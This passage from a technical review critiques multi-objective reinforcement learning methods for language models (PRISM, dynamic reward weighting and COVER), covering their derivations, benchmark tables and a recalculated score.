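Liang and colleagues object that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and makes them compete within one update. Their method, PRISM, instead trains a "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy for responses that fail on any reward. All of them share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects the policy. At each token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token under each prefix. PRISM combines these scores as

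$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1,$$

and samples the next token from the result. The user can change the weights $\alpha_k$ without retraining.

The difference from mixing rewards is smaller than the paper's title implies. In its derivation, each positive policy is the best one for its own reward under a KL penalty, so it is proportional to $\mu\, e^{\eta R_k}$, where $\mu$ is the reference policy and $1/\eta$ the strength of the penalty. Multiplying these policies with exponents $\alpha_k$ and dividing by the negative policy gives

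$$\pi^{*} \propto \mu\, \exp\left(\eta\left[\sum_k \alpha_k R_k - \gamma\, \psi\right]\right),$$

where $\psi$ is large if any reward is low. Without the term in $\psi$, this is exactly the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards with a KL penalty. With perfect optimisation, mixing policies would therefore reach the same trade-offs as mixing rewards. The nonlinear term could favour balanced responses, but its weight in the steering tests was only 0.05.

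The derivation concerns whole responses, whereas PRISM mixes the policies one token at a time. Suppose two policies choose the opening words A and B with equal probability. After B, they agree on how to continue. After A, there are two possible continuations. One policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. An equal mixture over whole responses starts with A 37.5% of the time, because neither continuation of A is likely under both policies. Mixing token by token starts with A half of the time, because the opening word is chosen before the policies disagree.

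The separate positive policies share an underlying network, so their gradients can still conflict during training. After each round, the mixed policy becomes the new reference, so the weights used in training affect what each policy learns. Other weights can be used after training, but the derivation does not guarantee that the resulting policy is the best one for those weights.

The table shows overall scores on two sets of science questions, ScienceQA and the harder GPQA. Each score averages format, accuracy and the share of responses that satisfy both.

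| Model | GRPO on summed rewards | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 63.2 | 63.3 | 71.3 as published, 65.9 recalculated |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

PRISM's published score for Qwen2.5-1.5B uses a GPQA average of 58.45, but the three components of that average have a mean of 47.62. Using the lower figure reduces PRISM's lead from 8.0 points to 2.6. On the DeepSeek model, accuracy accounts for only 1.1 points of PRISM's 17.8-point lead over GDPO. The rest comes from formatting and from responses that were both correct and well formatted. On tool calls, PRISM scored 95.2% for format and GDPO scored 93.8%, while both scored about 36% on strict accuracy. On helpfulness and harmlessness, PRISM beat the best baseline by between 0.04 and 0.15.

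In the steering test, Liang and colleagues gave one of three policies a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Each measure was highest when its own policy had the largest weight. In one example, a user asks for two cinema tickets. With most weight on correctness, the model calls the purchase tool, but with most weight on format or length, it calls a tool that looks up showtimes. The range of control looks narrow, because the highest strict accuracy was 31.5%, compared with 31.1% on the same questions in the main results. Three settings are also too few to show how well PRISM covers a Pareto front.

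With three rewards, running the policies in parallel raised the time per response from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds. Each token still requires four sets of calculations, so a busy server with no spare capacity could slow down much more. Measured peak memory stayed at 63.74 gigabytes, although Liang and colleagues say memory use grows with the number of policies.

PRISM computes a separate clipped loss for each reward, but each loss trains a different policy, and PRISM applies the preference weights through the logits. In an ablation on tool calls, replacing the reward-specific policies with one shared positive policy lowered the format score by 1.2 points and strict accuracy by 1.8. This change removes both the separate policies and the separate losses, so it does not repeat D3PO's comparison. A direct test would train a preference-conditioned language model twice on GDPO's normalised advantages,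 once with a single clipped loss and once with a clipped loss for each reward.

### Changing the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use a weighted sum but change the weights as the model learns. (They are a different group from Lu, Herman and Yu, who proved the convexity result.) They argue against fixed weights on the grounds that linear scalarization cannot reach the non-convex parts of a Pareto front. For expected rewards, this applies only if the network cannot represent the necessary mixtures of policies. They also note that the relation between the network's parameters and the returns is non-convex, but this is a separate optimisation problem.

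Lu and colleagues' simpler method keeps the user's weights and multiplies all rewards in a training step by a common factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger if the latest model has increased the hypervolume of the solutions found so far. Standard GRPO cancels this factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so the method should have no effect under GRPO unless the code adds another term to the reward after scaling it. The differences they found under GRPO, up to 0.018 in accuracy and 82 tokens in length, may therefore indicate how much results vary by chance.

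The other method needs no user preferences. It starts with equal weights and updates them by

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\tau I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\tau I_k}}, \qquad I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k,$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed. A reward gains weight if its own gradient is large or if following that gradient also helps the other rewards. Lu and colleagues effectively switched off clipping for this method so that the gradients of the separate rewards would add up exactly, and they report that doing so improved the results. Without clipping, weighting the losses and weighting the advantages are equivalent, so the experiment isolates the choice of weights from the order of weighting.

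Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clear steps. The table compares the adaptive weights with three fixed settings that gave accuracy a weight of 0.5, 0.334 or 0.25. Each result is an average over the non-dominated checkpoints from training.

| Algorithm | Measure | Range across fixed weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Accuracy | 0.830–0.836 | 0.836 |
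| GRPO | Tokens | 831–861 | 650 |
| GRPO | Clarity | 0.948–0.960 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Accuracy | 0.755–0.764 | 0.802 |
| REINFORCE | Tokens | 1,336–1,375 | 1,202 |
| REINFORCE | Clarity | 0.825–0.850 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Accuracy | 0.815–0.830 | 0.820 |
| RLOO | Tokens | 824–1,100 | 701 |
| RLOO | Clarity | 0.905–0.940 | 0.980 |

REINFORCE and RLOO are policy-gradient algorithms that, like GRPO, need no second network to estimate average scores. Adaptive weights shortened responses under all three algorithms. The reduction under GRPO was at least 181 tokens, which is larger than the chance differences above. Accuracy clearly improved only with REINFORCE.

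During training, the weight on brevity fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of that weight moved to accuracy. A run with the final weights fixed from the start would show whether changing the weights during training matters or whether the method only finds better fixed weights. If the weights settle and training converges, the final policy is also a stationary point of one fixed weighted sum, so the method offers no general way to converge to a policy on a non-convex part of the Pareto front.

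The reported fronts consist of checkpoints from single training runs, not policies for different users. On two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter responses were consistently less accurate and adaptive weights helped little.

### When easy rewards crowd out hard ones

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, also tested adaptive weights, along with eight other methods. Five of the nine methods combine rewards: fixed weights, dynamic weights, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, a Lagrangian method and PAMA, which solves an optimisation problem to choose the weights. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, work on gradients. Lu and Jiang define interference as a substantial fall in one objective from its peak while another improves.

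Interference between objectives depended more on the model than on the method. On two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, responses to mathematics problems became shorter and clearer, but accuracy dropped. Every method except PAMA, which failed to learn, lost at least 0.10 from its peak accuracy, and MGDA lost 0.42 on the base model. On Qwen3-1.7B, only fixed weights caused interference, and every other method except PAMA improved all three objectives together. Among larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B lost accuracy, while Qwen3-8B did not. The earlier success of adaptive weights on Qwen3-8B was therefore on a model where these objectives hardly conflict.

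Fixed weights were therefore the problem on Qwen3-1.7B but not the main problem on the Qwen2.5 models, where adaptive and gradient-level methods also failed. Lu and Jiang did not test GDPO or GAPO. GAPO is a gradient-level method for language models that needs one backward pass per objective. Their main runs used REINFORCE without clipping, but switching to clipped GRPO hardly changed which models showed interference. Both the REINFORCE and GRPO runs used one combined loss, so comparing them does not test separate clipping.

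Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on accuracy alone to check that the rewards were competing. It reached an accuracy of 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it was trained on all three objectives with equal fixed weights. Rewards also competed on other tasks. When a model was trained to write correct and short programs, the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed all tests fell from 57% to 42%. Summaries of news articles shrank from 44 tokens to about four and lost most of their content.

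The definition of brevity probably made this worse. A response earned the reward if it was shorter than the average of all training responses so far. As responses got shorter, the average fell, so the model was always under pressure to shorten them further. The fixed 4,000-token limit in the GDPO experiments had no such effect. Because the brevity threshold kept changing, this experiment did not measure trade-offs on one fixed Pareto front.

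Lu and Jiang explain interference through covariance. For a small KL-penalised step of size $\eta$ on the combined score, each objective changes by approximately

$$\Delta J_m \approx \eta \sum_j w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j),$$

averaged over prompts. Suppose that accuracy has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.10 with brevity. With only these two rewards, accuracy falls if its weight is below 0.29, because the push towards brevity then outweighs the push towards correct answers.

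The formula fits one of Lu and Jiang's results well. On an instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of training prompts, and helpfulness ended slightly below its starting value. But the formula does not explain their main result, on mathematics problems, where the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, yet test accuracy still fell from about 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang reply that the formula describes only one update at a time. Poor generalisation is another possible explanation, because they measured covariance on training problems and accuracy on test problems, and the training set contained only 300 problems.

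They attribute the differences between models to stalled optimisation, which can occur if a model initially gives the best response a low probability or if the gradients from different tokens cancel. They derive a condition that is sufficient to prevent stalling but not necessary, so a model that fails to meet it may still train well.

Their remedy, COVER, raises a reward's weight whenever the covariance between that reward and the clipped advantages falls below a target. On Qwen2.5-1.5B with the highest target, accuracy fell 0.101 from its peak instead of 0.149, and final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435. The covariance never reached this target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total. Brevity fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Much of the improvement may therefore come from trading brevity for accuracy, which a larger fixed accuracy weight might also have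 done.

COVER did not prevent the summaries from losing their content. On a 7-billion-parameter model, only one of the tested targets reliably reduced the drop in accuracy while also ending with higher accuracy than fixed weights. COVER's clearest success was on Qwen3-1.7B, where accuracy fell 0.04 from its peak, compared with 0.20 under fixed weights. Its final accuracy there was 0.65, the highest of the ten methods.
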